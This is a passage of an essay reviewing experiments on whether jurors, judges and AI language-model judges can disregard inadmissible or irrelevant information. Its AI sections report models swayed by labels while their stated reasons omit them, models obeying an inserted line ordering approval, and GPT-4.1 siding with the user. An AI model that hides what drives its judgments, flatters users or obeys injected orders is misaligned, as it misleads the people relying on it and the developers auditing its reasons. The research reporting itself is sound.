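| The judge excluded it because the recording was too unclear to make out | 24% |

The students who learned that the recording was unclear behaved as if they had never heard of the call. But a sensible juror would have given no weight to a recording that nobody can make out, even without an instruction. The missing warrant is a better test of whether jurors can disregard evidence, because it does not make the man's words any less believable. When the warrant was missing, the instruction removed a little under half of the call's effect.

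The students obeyed an accuracy-based exclusion but only partly obeyed a policy-based one. This is a problem for courts, because policy-based rules often exclude evidence that jurors have good reason to believe. Explaining a ruling does not always help. Kerri Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors disregarded a past conviction only when the judge did not explain the legal reason for excluding it.

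Discredited information can still affect people's judgments. In a 1994 experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt, a confederate of the researchers told some students something unpleasant about a teaching assistant. Students who heard nothing bad rated the assistant 9.33 out of 10 for niceness, and those who heard the story rated her 6.58. When the confederate added that they shouldn't have passed the story on, the rating was barely higher, at 6.71. When the confederate said that the story was about someone else, the rating rose only to 8.09.

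Which side the evidence favours may also matter. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (1981), William Thompson, Geoffrey Fong and David Rosenhan showed a videotaped trial to 288 mock jurors, who voted alone and then in groups. Inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour made them less likely to convict, but evidence against the defendant made no significant difference. It also made no difference whether the judge stressed the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict. Jurors may find it easier to set aside a reason to convict than a reason to doubt, since the criminal standard of proof already requires them to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt.

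Other experiments suggest that jurors' ability to ignore evidence depends on the evidence itself. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009), mock jurors ignored neutral items but not unusual ones. In a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues, an incriminating tape swayed verdicts when the rest of the case was weak. When the rest of the case was strong, the tape had no effect regardless of what the judge said about it, much as the criminal record in the earlier worked example could not change a correct verdict.

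### Why disregarding is hard

Some jurors may not want to disregard what they have heard. A juror who believes a confession may think it unjust to free the person who made it. Psychologists also describe "reactance", people's tendency to resist when someone restricts their freedom. In one experiment, people who supported a position largely reversed their view when told they had "no choice" but to agree with it. A juror who resents the judge's order may pay more attention to the forbidden evidence.

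Even jurors who try to ignore what they have heard may fail. Daniel Wegner's theory of "ironic processes" holds that people who suppress a thought must keep checking that they are not having it, which keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. When Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, the students still did so more than once a minute, and they thought of it more often afterwards, when they no longer had to suppress it.

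Sklansky objects that this experiment is about forgetting, while judges ask jurors only to leave something out of their reasons for a verdict. A juror could think about a confession throughout the deliberations and still vote to acquit because the remaining evidence is insufficient.

That defence works less well if the confession has already changed how the juror sees the remaining evidence. According to a view that psychologists trace to the philosopher Spinoza, people believe a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, when they may have already built other beliefs on it. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that every note was fake, students with high scores expected to do well at a real version of the task, and students with low scores expected to do badly. One student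 had attributed her high score to her love of Sylvia Plath's poetry, and she kept that explanation after the score was discredited.

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's "story model" applies a similar idea to trials. Jurors fit the evidence into a story, which then affects how they interpret later evidence. A confession heard early could make a nervous witness look like an accomplice, and striking out the confession would not make the witness look innocent again. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to drop evidence from them.

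Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, is a familiar example of this kind of contamination. Courts regularly ask people to overcome this bias, for instance when jurors decide whether a driver should have foreseen an accident. Hindsight bias resembles what economists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of judging what a less informed person would think.

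The difference between these explanations matters a lot in practice. If jurors are unwilling to ignore the evidence, a good reason may persuade them. If the evidence has changed how they understand everything else, they may be unable to ignore it however hard they try, and blinding is safer. The wiretap experiment favours the first explanation, because convictions went all the way back to 24% when jurors were given a good reason. The teaching assistant's incomplete recovery favours the second.

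### Experiments on judges

Judges might do better than jurors because they have legal training and practice at setting evidence aside, and are more likely to accept the reasons for excluding it. But they usually decide alone, and they may be too confident to take precautions. Wistrich and colleagues found only one earlier experiment on the question, by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos in 1994. In that experiment, evidence that a defendant had taken safety measures after an accident influenced judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults, even though the judges knew a colleague had ruled it inadmissible.

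Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 sitting judges at five training conferences and gave each judge a subset of seven written cases to decide. For each case, a control group did not receive the inadmissible information, while other judges received it and were supposed to disregard it. In most cases, these judges first ruled on whether it was admissible.

| Information to disregard | Decision | Control group | Judges who should have disregarded it |
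|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Mean award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Mean award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Mean award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Mean sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
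| What a police search found | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Unlawfully obtained confession | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

In the settlement scenario, a delivery company's truck hit a schoolteacher, who lost an arm. The company admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. During failed settlement talks, some of them had learned how much the teacher would accept, and the questionnaire reminded them that the talks were inadmissible. The teacher's demand still acted as an anchor, a number that shifts later judgments towards it.

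A few very large awards inflated the means, so they overstate the typical response. The low demand reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1 million. The two control groups' means differed by nearly $600,000 even though they read almost the same case, but Wistrich and colleagues did not consider that difference reliable. Still, both demands shifted the whole range of awards, and both effects were statistically significant.

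In the privilege scenario, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit, but on a tape of a conversation with his lawyer, he admitted he had been too nervous to ask for one. Judges who ruled the tape privileged were still much less likely to find for him than judges who never learned of it. In the sexual-history scenario, a student accused of assault at a fraternity party said the woman had consented. Judges who excluded testimony about her sexual history were less than half as likely to convict as judges who never saw it.

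Both comparisons leave out the judges who admitted the evidence, so the remaining judges might have differed from the control group from the start. But the differences remain when all the judges are included. Of all the judges who learned of the tape, 28% found for the consultant, compared with 56% of the control group. Of all those who learned of the sexual history, 17% convicted, compared with 49%.

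The fraud convictions had a weaker effect. The plaintiff was a mechanic injured by a defective machine, and the most recent conviction was fourteen years old. Judges who excluded the convictions awarded 12% less on average, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075). Of the seven scenarios, this one has the exclusion rule most clearly meant to protect accuracy, so the study gives only modest evidence that judges misuse material that courts exclude for that reason.

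In the sentencing scenario, a drug offender had cooperated with prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them. He revealed that he had helped to make methamphetamine and that a 15-year-old girl had tried it. Every judge in the control group gave the minimum sentence of 78 months, except one whom the researchers excluded for going below the permitted range. Of the 13 judges who learned about the girl and refused to raise the offence level, only six gave the minimum.

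Judges can fail to disregard information without becoming less accurate. The consultant's admission was the best evidence in his case, and judges who let it sway them were probably more likely to reach the right answer, though they undermined the privilege. Being swayed by the settlement demands is closer to a real error, because a negotiator can name almost any figure.

### When judges did disregard

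Both exceptions came from criminal procedure. In one, a police officer smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and decided whether the search had been justified. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, although hindsight bias should have made the second group more favourable to the officer.

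In the other, police kept questioning a robbery suspect after he had twice asked for a lawyer. He confessed and correctly described where the robber had dropped his mask and gun, a detail the police had not told him. All but one of the 54 judges who learned of the confession excluded it, and they convicted at almost the same rate as judges who had never heard of it.

These results rule out large effects better than small ones. Wistrich and colleagues calculated that the search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points.

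Wistrich and colleagues doubted that judges simply take constitutional rights more seriously, since judges also care about lawyer-client privilege. They suggested that judges may have rules of thumb for common kinds of search, such as distrusting an officer who relies on a smell. In the confession scenario, judges may have compensated by demanding stronger proof from the other evidence. Judges may also be more careful when a higher court is likely to check their work. Appeal courts seldom overturn a damages award or an acquittal, but they do review convictions and rulings on searches. The researchers offered this explanation tentatively, and seven scenarios are too few to test it.

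The judges may have been able to disregard the evidence in the other scenarios but chosen not to because they wanted a just result. Wistrich and colleagues thought this plausible for the sexual-history case but not for the settlement demands, where wanting a just result would not obviously lead judges to lower awards in one group and raise them in the other.

Their main proposal was to keep the information away from the judge who decides. A judge who oversees settlement talks should not then try the case. Courts could assign two judges to each case, one for the merits and one for everything else, and have them swap roles in the next. Some federal courts already divide the work this way, so using a second judge, which Sinnott-Armstrong thought too cumbersome, is workable in at least some places. The drawback is that two judges must learn the case.

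### Do instructions help at all?

Sklansky thinks lawyers and psychologists have judged instructions by the wrong standard. They usually ask whether an instruction removes every trace of the evidence, when reducing the evidence's influence might be enough. Sklansky listed 33 published studies on mock jurors and found that instructions worked in some, failed in others and occasionally backfired.

In the earlier worked example, overweighting a criminal record did harm only if the factfinder treated it as more than three-to-one evidence. An instruction that lowered that weight from nine-to-one to two-to-one would have prevented every wrongful conviction that the record caused. But an experimenter who asked for probabilities would have reported that the instruction failed, because the record would still have had some influence.

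Sklansky also found flaws in how researchers had tested instructions:

- Some compared jurors who heard the evidence and an instruction with jurors who never heard the evidence. To learn whether an instruction helps, they also needed jurors who heard the evidence without one.
- Most did not let jurors deliberate, although jurors who discuss a case remind one another to leave inadmissible evidence out.
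- Some used instructions that made little sense. In one study, jurors could use a defendant's record only to help determine "the identity of the person who committed the bank robbery", which was the main question in the case.
- Some treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that an instruction did nothing.

The results also depend on what researchers ask. In a 1994 study by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, the judge's instruction changed deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their private beliefs about guilt. A researcher who asked only about beliefs would have missed that the jurors had followed the instruction.

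In a 1973 study from the London School of Economics, W. R. Cornish and A. P. Sealy found that a past conviction made mock jurors more likely to convict only when the earlier crime resembled the new one, as Old Chief's did. Instructing the jurors to disregard the past conviction eliminated the effect. Sklansky complains that later authors often described this result as mixed, or as showing that the instruction didn't help.

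Sklansky suspects that journals and researchers have also favoured results in which instructions fail. Such a bias is plausible but hard to measure. Steblay and colleagues calculated that it would take many unpublished null results to explain away their findings, but their calculation does not show how much selective publication has inflated the effects.

The first of Sklansky's criticisms applies to the experiments on judges. Wistrich and colleagues compared judges who should have disregarded the evidence with judges who never received it. This tests whether judges disregard evidence perfectly, but not whether excluding it reduces its influence. The closest available test of that is to compare the judges who excluded the evidence with those who chose to admit it. In all three scenarios with figures for both groups, the decisions of judges who admitted the evidence differed more from the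 control group's, as one would expect if exclusion reduces its influence. For example, 7.7% of those who admitted the sexual history convicted, compared with 20% of those who excluded it. But only 12 or 13 judges admitted the evidence in each scenario, none of the differences was significant, and these judges presumably thought the evidence was stronger to begin with.

Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, included the comparison that Sklansky wanted. They first tried four additions to the standard instruction on 322 people:

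- asking jurors at the start to commit to disregarding inadmissible evidence
- asking them for advice that would help future jurors do so
- having the judge explain why the evidence deserved little weight
- having the defence lawyer question why the prosecution had brought it up

None had a significant effect alone. Only the interaction of all four did, out of 15 effects tested, which could easily be chance.

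They then tested the full package on 624 new participants, who read about a man charged with murder after a shooting in a bar. He claimed self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction.

| What the mock jurors received | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
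| The conviction, an instruction and the four additions | 37.2% |

The differences among the four groups were not significant overall (p = 0.371). Sandberg and colleagues present this result as further evidence that instructions don't work, but it can't be, because the conviction barely changed the verdicts and so left the instruction almost no effect to remove.

Their evidence for the package is also weak. Its advantage over the ordinary instruction was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. On the more usual two-tailed test, p was 0.098. They write that jurors with the ordinary instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

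Even if the package does lower convictions, it may not do so by helping jurors disregard the record. Jurors who received it convicted less often than those who never heard of the record. The package included a closing argument in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the old conviction because its case was weak. This argument for acquittal could have lowered the conviction rate without making jurors better at ignoring evidence.

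## Does irrelevant information sway AI judges?

An instruction to disregard evidence can help only if the evidence would otherwise have had an effect, and the old conviction in Sandberg and colleagues' experiment had little effect. So the first step with an AI judge is to test how a cue affects its judgments when it has no instructions about that cue.

The effect of irrelevant information depends heavily on what the information is. Sad stories mostly don't change language models' verdicts when a clear rule decides the case, but a label giving the year a text was written causes some models to reverse a large share of their verdicts.

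### Sympathy for the defendant

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The defendant had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Some judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that undermined it. In some versions the defendant regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question.

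Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 25 times in each of the four versions. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students. These are the shares that upheld the conviction, worked out from Posner and Saran's figures:

| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent for conviction, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent for conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
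| Precedent against conviction, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent against conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Precedent reliably affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges were reliably affected by sympathy but not by precedent. However, the effect of sympathy on the judges comes almost entirely from the first row of the table, and only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case. The judges were also twice as likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction when precedent was against it as when precedent supported it, which sympathy cannot explain. Posner and Saran suspect that this result is due to the small sample.

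GPT-4o did not follow precedent very closely either. It upheld about three quarters of the convictions that precedent undermined, perhaps because it had learned from legal texts that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

Telling GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy did not make sympathy affect its decisions. The model typically mentioned the sympathetic defendant's work for reconciliation and then set it aside. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the unsympathetic defendant's. They describe this as behaving more like a human judge, although the human judges tended to do the opposite.

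Posner and Saran then ran the case on newer models, including eight runs with models that could take in the whole case file. The sympathetic man did better in three of those eight runs and worse in one. His character made no reliable difference in the other four, including both runs of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had read summaries. But by their own account, they summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent, and GPT-4o received the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which contained the cues, in full. It seems more likely that models differ, and that the differences are not very stable, since GPT-4.1 showed a sympathy effect at one setting for randomness and none at another.

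In a second case, about a car accident, 61 human judges responded to neither the law nor sympathy, but most of the models Posner and Saran tested responded to the law alone.

### Is indifference to sympathy a virtue?

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o's indifference makes it a better judge. They argue that laws are incomplete and that a good judge sometimes departs from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the law students, and that few people would prefer students to experienced judges.

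The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because someone can be a worse judge overall and still be better at ignoring one irrelevant fact. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where judges could legally consider only whether a defendant would flee. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Part of the reason was that, despite this rule, many judges also weighed the seriousness of the crime and public safety.

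A model's indifference to facts such as remorse is a fault only if the people who wrote the rule wanted judges to use discretion. The war-crimes appeal was about what the law requires for guilt, and remorse after the war hardly bears on that. But courts commonly consider remorse in sentencing, and a model that ignored it there too would be too harsh on the people for whom the law allows leniency.

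### Hardship stories

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested emotional appeals in more routine decisions. They gave eight language models nine cases involving grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, below the required 680. One version of the file adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger. Another adds an equally long passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700. A sound decision-maker would reject the application in the first two versions and approve it in the third.

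Overall, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by 0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages. But the main prompts called the stories inadmissible, so this figure doesn't show how models respond without that instruction. In follow-up experiments, the rate rose by 1.0 point when Chun and Elkins labelled the story "applicant statement" and gave no instruction about it, and by 2.4 points when they put the story among the case facts and deleted the rules against using personal narratives.

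Neither rise differs reliably from zero. Chun and Elkins call the second one practically negligible, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +5.8 points, well past the three-point limit they had set for a negligible effect. They also used separate experiments to remove the various hints that the story didn't count, rather than removing them all at once.

The larger limitation is that most of these cases require only a comparison between two numbers, such as 672 and 680, which a story cannot change. Chun and Elkins also tried three vaguer cases, where the average shift was 2.3 points. The shift was 8.2 points in the case that asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. That estimate is too imprecise to establish an effect, but a vague standard like this is where one would expect to find one.

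Two of the grade appeals are weak evidence for another reason. When Chun and Elkins changed the facts so that the right answer changed, the models gave the new correct answer only 44% and 55% of the time. Since the models often ignored relevant facts, the fact that they also ignored a sad story is little evidence that they can tell relevant information from irrelevant information.

Chun and Elkins also tested five immigration cases. The stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points overall, a small but statistically reliable effect, and by 6.1 points for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The stories made no difference in an asylum case that included accounts of torture.

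The models were reportedly about a hundred times less sensitive to framing than people, but this ratio means little because the human figures come from other experiments with different tasks. The models' resistance was also specific to emotion. An inserted line ordering them to approve regardless of the rules swayed seven of the eight models and shifted decisions by 51 points.

### Labels

AI judges often have no threshold to check and must form an opinion, such as which of two answers is better. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. After each pair, they added an invented label for each text, saying, for example, that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. Then they swapped the labels and asked again.

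The shift is how many percentage points more often a model chose the first text when it carried the favoured label. A 71-point shift, for example, could mean choosing it 85% of the time with the favoured label and 14% with the other.

| Judge | Creative texts: 2025 over 1950 | Creative texts: educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 |
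| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 |

The models also preferred texts labelled as human-written to texts labelled as machine-written, by 7 to 45 points on the creative pairs. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect.

Each model also had to give a short reason for its choice, and these reasons seldom mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date when judging creative texts, although the date shifted its choices by 71 points. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma in 46%, yet their choices shifted by 32 and 37 points. A developer who checked for this problem by reading the stated reasons would therefore usually miss it, and a model that mentions a label may still be relying on it.

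Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the labels as irrelevant, which is too strict for some of them. An explanation of a scientific question from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that cannot check every claim has some reason to prefer a newer one. The date is weak evidence, and any error lies in how much weight the judge gives it. This reasoning hardly applies to a short story. On average, the labels moved verdicts more for creative texts (about 23 points) than for factual answers (about 18), so they seem to matter most when the texts themselves give the judge the least basis for choosing.

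The results show that a judge can have this fault without showing it. They are a poor guide to how much of it a current model has, because the six models varied enormously and all are at least a generation old by late 2026.

### Prestige and victims

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether irrelevant details sway models' judgments of short legal stories. In one, five models judged an employment-discrimination claim against either an ordinary company or a prestigious one, and all five awarded more against the prestigious company. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's average award rose from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. In earlier research, people awarded about three times as much against prestigious companies, a ratio close to Gemini's and higher than the other four models'.

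Again, the cue may be partly relevant. A prestigious company is probably richer, and an award meant partly to punish may reasonably be larger for a rich defendant. But Liu asked for compensation, and a defendant's wealth is a weaker reason to increase a compensatory award.

An expert witness's university mattered much less. Models rated the likelihood of a death sentence on a scale of 1 to 10 after an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testified about the defendant's mental state. The expert's university changed their ratings by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 in research on people.

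The models judged victims more favourably. They rated the morality of a student named Lucia, who had lent a classmate her iPad. If the classmate broke it, Lucia's rating rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, although she had done nothing different. In the human benchmark, it rose by 0.5 points.

Liu reports that models, unlike people, did not rate a sexual-assault victim lower for having first consented and then asked to stop. But only two models rated both this victim and one who had never consented, and they gave each woman 9 out of 9. Because 9 is the top of the scale, these ratings cannot reveal much about how the models judge either woman.

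Liu averaged about ten answers per version, and the answers varied widely, with Gemini's awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million. With so few runs, only the company result deserves much confidence, because the effect was in the same direction in all five models.

### The skill of the advocate

A court should respond to good arguments, so an advocate's influence is harder to classify as an error. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge must be open to persuasion to give the parties a hearing, but isn't deciding the case if they always side with the better speaker.

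The study used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed, so neither answer was plainly wrong. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided between arguments by two different advocates. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate should have won half the time if its skill made no difference.

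The stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to 90% of the time. For the large commercial models, the range was about 66% to 79%.

To see how much of that influence was improper, Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal substance from style by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weak advocates lost because they had missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. It helped only slightly, which suggests that presentation played a large role. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both ranked GPT-5.1 first, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges generally did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings aren't a firm standard of quality either.

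The order of the arguments is a cleaner test because it carries no legal weight. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order and found that between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The lowest figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be noise. Even without any arguments, that model departed from its usual answer about 8% of the time, so two runs of the same case could disagree up to 15% of the time by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steadier without arguments, so chance alone would not explain the change in 18% of its verdicts.

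The judge with the 58% figure was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on its lowest reasoning setting. The advocates' skill had less effect on it than on any other judge, but when Suttle and Lillis gave it an argument for one side only, it abandoned its original view 82% of the time. Skill apparently mattered less because the model couldn't tell which advocate was better. Low sensitivity to a cue is therefore not enough to show good judgment, and the same doubt applies to Chun and Elkins's two grade appeals.

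### Distracting text

Some irrelevant information favours nobody but still causes mistakes. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, often containing a number, to school arithmetic problems, and the language models of the time solved far fewer of them. This resembles the dilution effect in people, but the cause may be simpler, since a model that used the irrelevant number in its calculation would get the wrong answer.

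Irrelevant text still sometimes misled models that reason at length before answering. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that such models were more than twice as likely to get a mathematics problem wrong when it ended with a remark about cats sleeping for most of their lives. They had searched for phrases that cause errors, so ordinary irrelevant text should do less harm, and a doubled error rate can still be low if the model seldom errs. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

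Chun and Elkins (2026) report a more reassuring result. In four extra cases, they used unusual cut-offs, such as a credit score of 723, so that the models could not rely on familiar ones. Three models decided every case correctly, whether the added passage was emotional or merely irrelevant. However, the rule in each case stated which number mattered. Many legal files are more like school problems, where the solver has to work that out.

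### A record with gaps

The cues discussed so far should have little or no influence on a judge's decision, but a useful source can do as much harm if it is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies judges that check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. Lawyers and engineers constantly have to check this because new regulations and standards replace old ones.

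Shah and colleagues used 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. Four AI judges saw an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of that standard and its replacement. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the judges normally had to infer it. The comparison set was 48 older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing, so citing them was still correct.

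When the judges also received an accurate record of which documents had replaced which, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those 24 old documents as "in force".

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 caught, 6 false alarms | 1 caught, 0 false alarms | 22 caught, 6 false alarms |
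| GPT-5.5 | 23 caught, 8 false alarms | 9 caught, 0 false alarms | 23 caught, 8 false alarms |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 caught, 9 false alarms | 9 caught, 4 false alarms | 17 caught, 7 false alarms |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 caught, 6 false alarms | 0 caught, 0 false alarms | 5 caught, 1 false alarm |

Catches are counted out of the 24 outdated documents missing from the record, and false alarms out of the 48 documents still in force. Every judge caught fewer outdated documents with the record than without it, even though it could still see both documents. Most of the time, it accepted the faulty answer without comment.

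The record had this effect even when it said only "no replacement recorded", which was true. The four judges then caught 6, 10, 11 and 0. Letting them report a conflict between the record and the documents helped with Gemini, which reported one for 14 of the 24, but the other three rarely or never used the option.

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The false alarms returned as well. The record had been right about every document that was merely updated, so a judge that weighed the two sources against each other had no reason to start objecting to those. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges mostly switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents. (A few of the false alarms are debatable, because the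 newer document described a new version of the same protocol.)

Whether to delete the record therefore depends on how much is missing from it. Suppose that a missed replacement and a false alarm are equally bad, and that the two kinds of document are equally common. Across all 96 cases, GPT-5.5 made 10 errors with the documents alone, none when it also had the complete record, and 15 when the record was missing half the replacements. If errors rise in proportion to the share of replacements missing, GPT-5.5 makes more errors with the record than without it once more than about a third are missing. For Gemini, which relied more on the record, the threshold is about a quarter.

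When half of the record was missing, GPT-5.5 made 9 errors and Gemini made 8 if the record was kept with the warning added, slightly fewer than if it was deleted. Without the warning, all of the errors they made with the record came from letting outdated documents through, whereas with it, 14 of the 17 were objections to documents that were still in force.

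## Can a language model disregard what it has seen?

In their experiment, Shah and colleagues warned AI judges to distrust a source. Developers often make a harder request, that a model decide as if it had never seen a piece of information. In most experiments on this, the instruction changed the model's answers but did not restore the ones it would have given without the information. The newest commercial models did much better in one test, though some did so only when the prompt had a particular format.

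Researchers can study this more precisely in models than in people. To learn how a juror would have voted without hearing a confession, they have to ask a different juror. With a model, they can delete the confession from the context and run the same model again.

### Race and gender in yes-or-no decisions

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this method on 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. "Yes" always favoured the person concerned. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither gender nor race and called the person "they". They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model.

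A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so Christian and Mazor could measure how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" or "no". They used the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", in units called logits. The two answers are equally likely at zero, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from their own blinded answers, in either direction.

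| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 3.85 logits | 1.34 logits |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy of the case, with an instruction to consider only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

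A gap of 3.85 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 47, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. Every instruction made the gap larger.

Yet the differences between racial groups and between men and women mostly shrank. Suppose a model's blinded answer to a loan application is 2 logits, and it gives 3 for a man and 1 for a woman. The man has a 2-logit advantage, and each answer is 1 logit from the blinded one. If an instruction makes the model answer 7 for both, the man's advantage disappears, but each answer is now 5 logits from the blinded one. Something like this happened when Christian and Mazor told the models to ignore race and gender, because both models became more inclined to say "yes" overall. A bank that checked only for equal treatment would think the instruction had worked, although the model might now be approving loans it would otherwise have refused.

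Averages can also hide reversals in individual cases. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. Both models also still favoured Black people after each of the first three instructions in the table.

These gaps don't show how many decisions changed. Moving from a 95% chance of "yes" to 99.9% is a shift of about four logits, but the answer is "yes" either way. The blinded prompts also contained none of the special instructions. Adding any sentence to a prompt can shift a model's answer, so part of the rise from 3.85 to 9.24 may come from the wording of the question rather than race or gender. Adding the same instructions to the blinded cases would have separated the two effects.

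### Asking a copy that never saw the information

Christian and Mazor's remedy was a tool that lets a model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which sees only that prompt. A model that has read the full case can redact it, ask the copy for a decision and read the reply.

The models used the tool only some of the time. GPT-4.1 called the copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them, and almost never when told not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, it removed every explicit mention of them from its requests, but a third of those requests still contained "he" or "she". Most of Qwen's requests also contained gendered pronouns. Sometimes a model sent the facts but left out the question.

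Christian and Mazor therefore did the redaction themselves and gave the models the copy's answer. Both models usually followed it. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than with any instruction alone, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. This is expected, because the copy's answer is the blinded answer. A developer who trusts the copy could use its answer directly, so that a model that has seen the redacted information can't overrule it.

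In a second test, by Christian and Mazor, the model that knew which side was the user's also made the final judgment. They wrote 60 disputes, for instance between flatmates over cleaning, with an account from each side. The model always read both accounts, and the researchers changed only their order and which one belonged to the user. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when the position was the user's. Telling the model to ignore who the user was reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic (biased in the user's favour) made it biased against the user by 5.94 logits.

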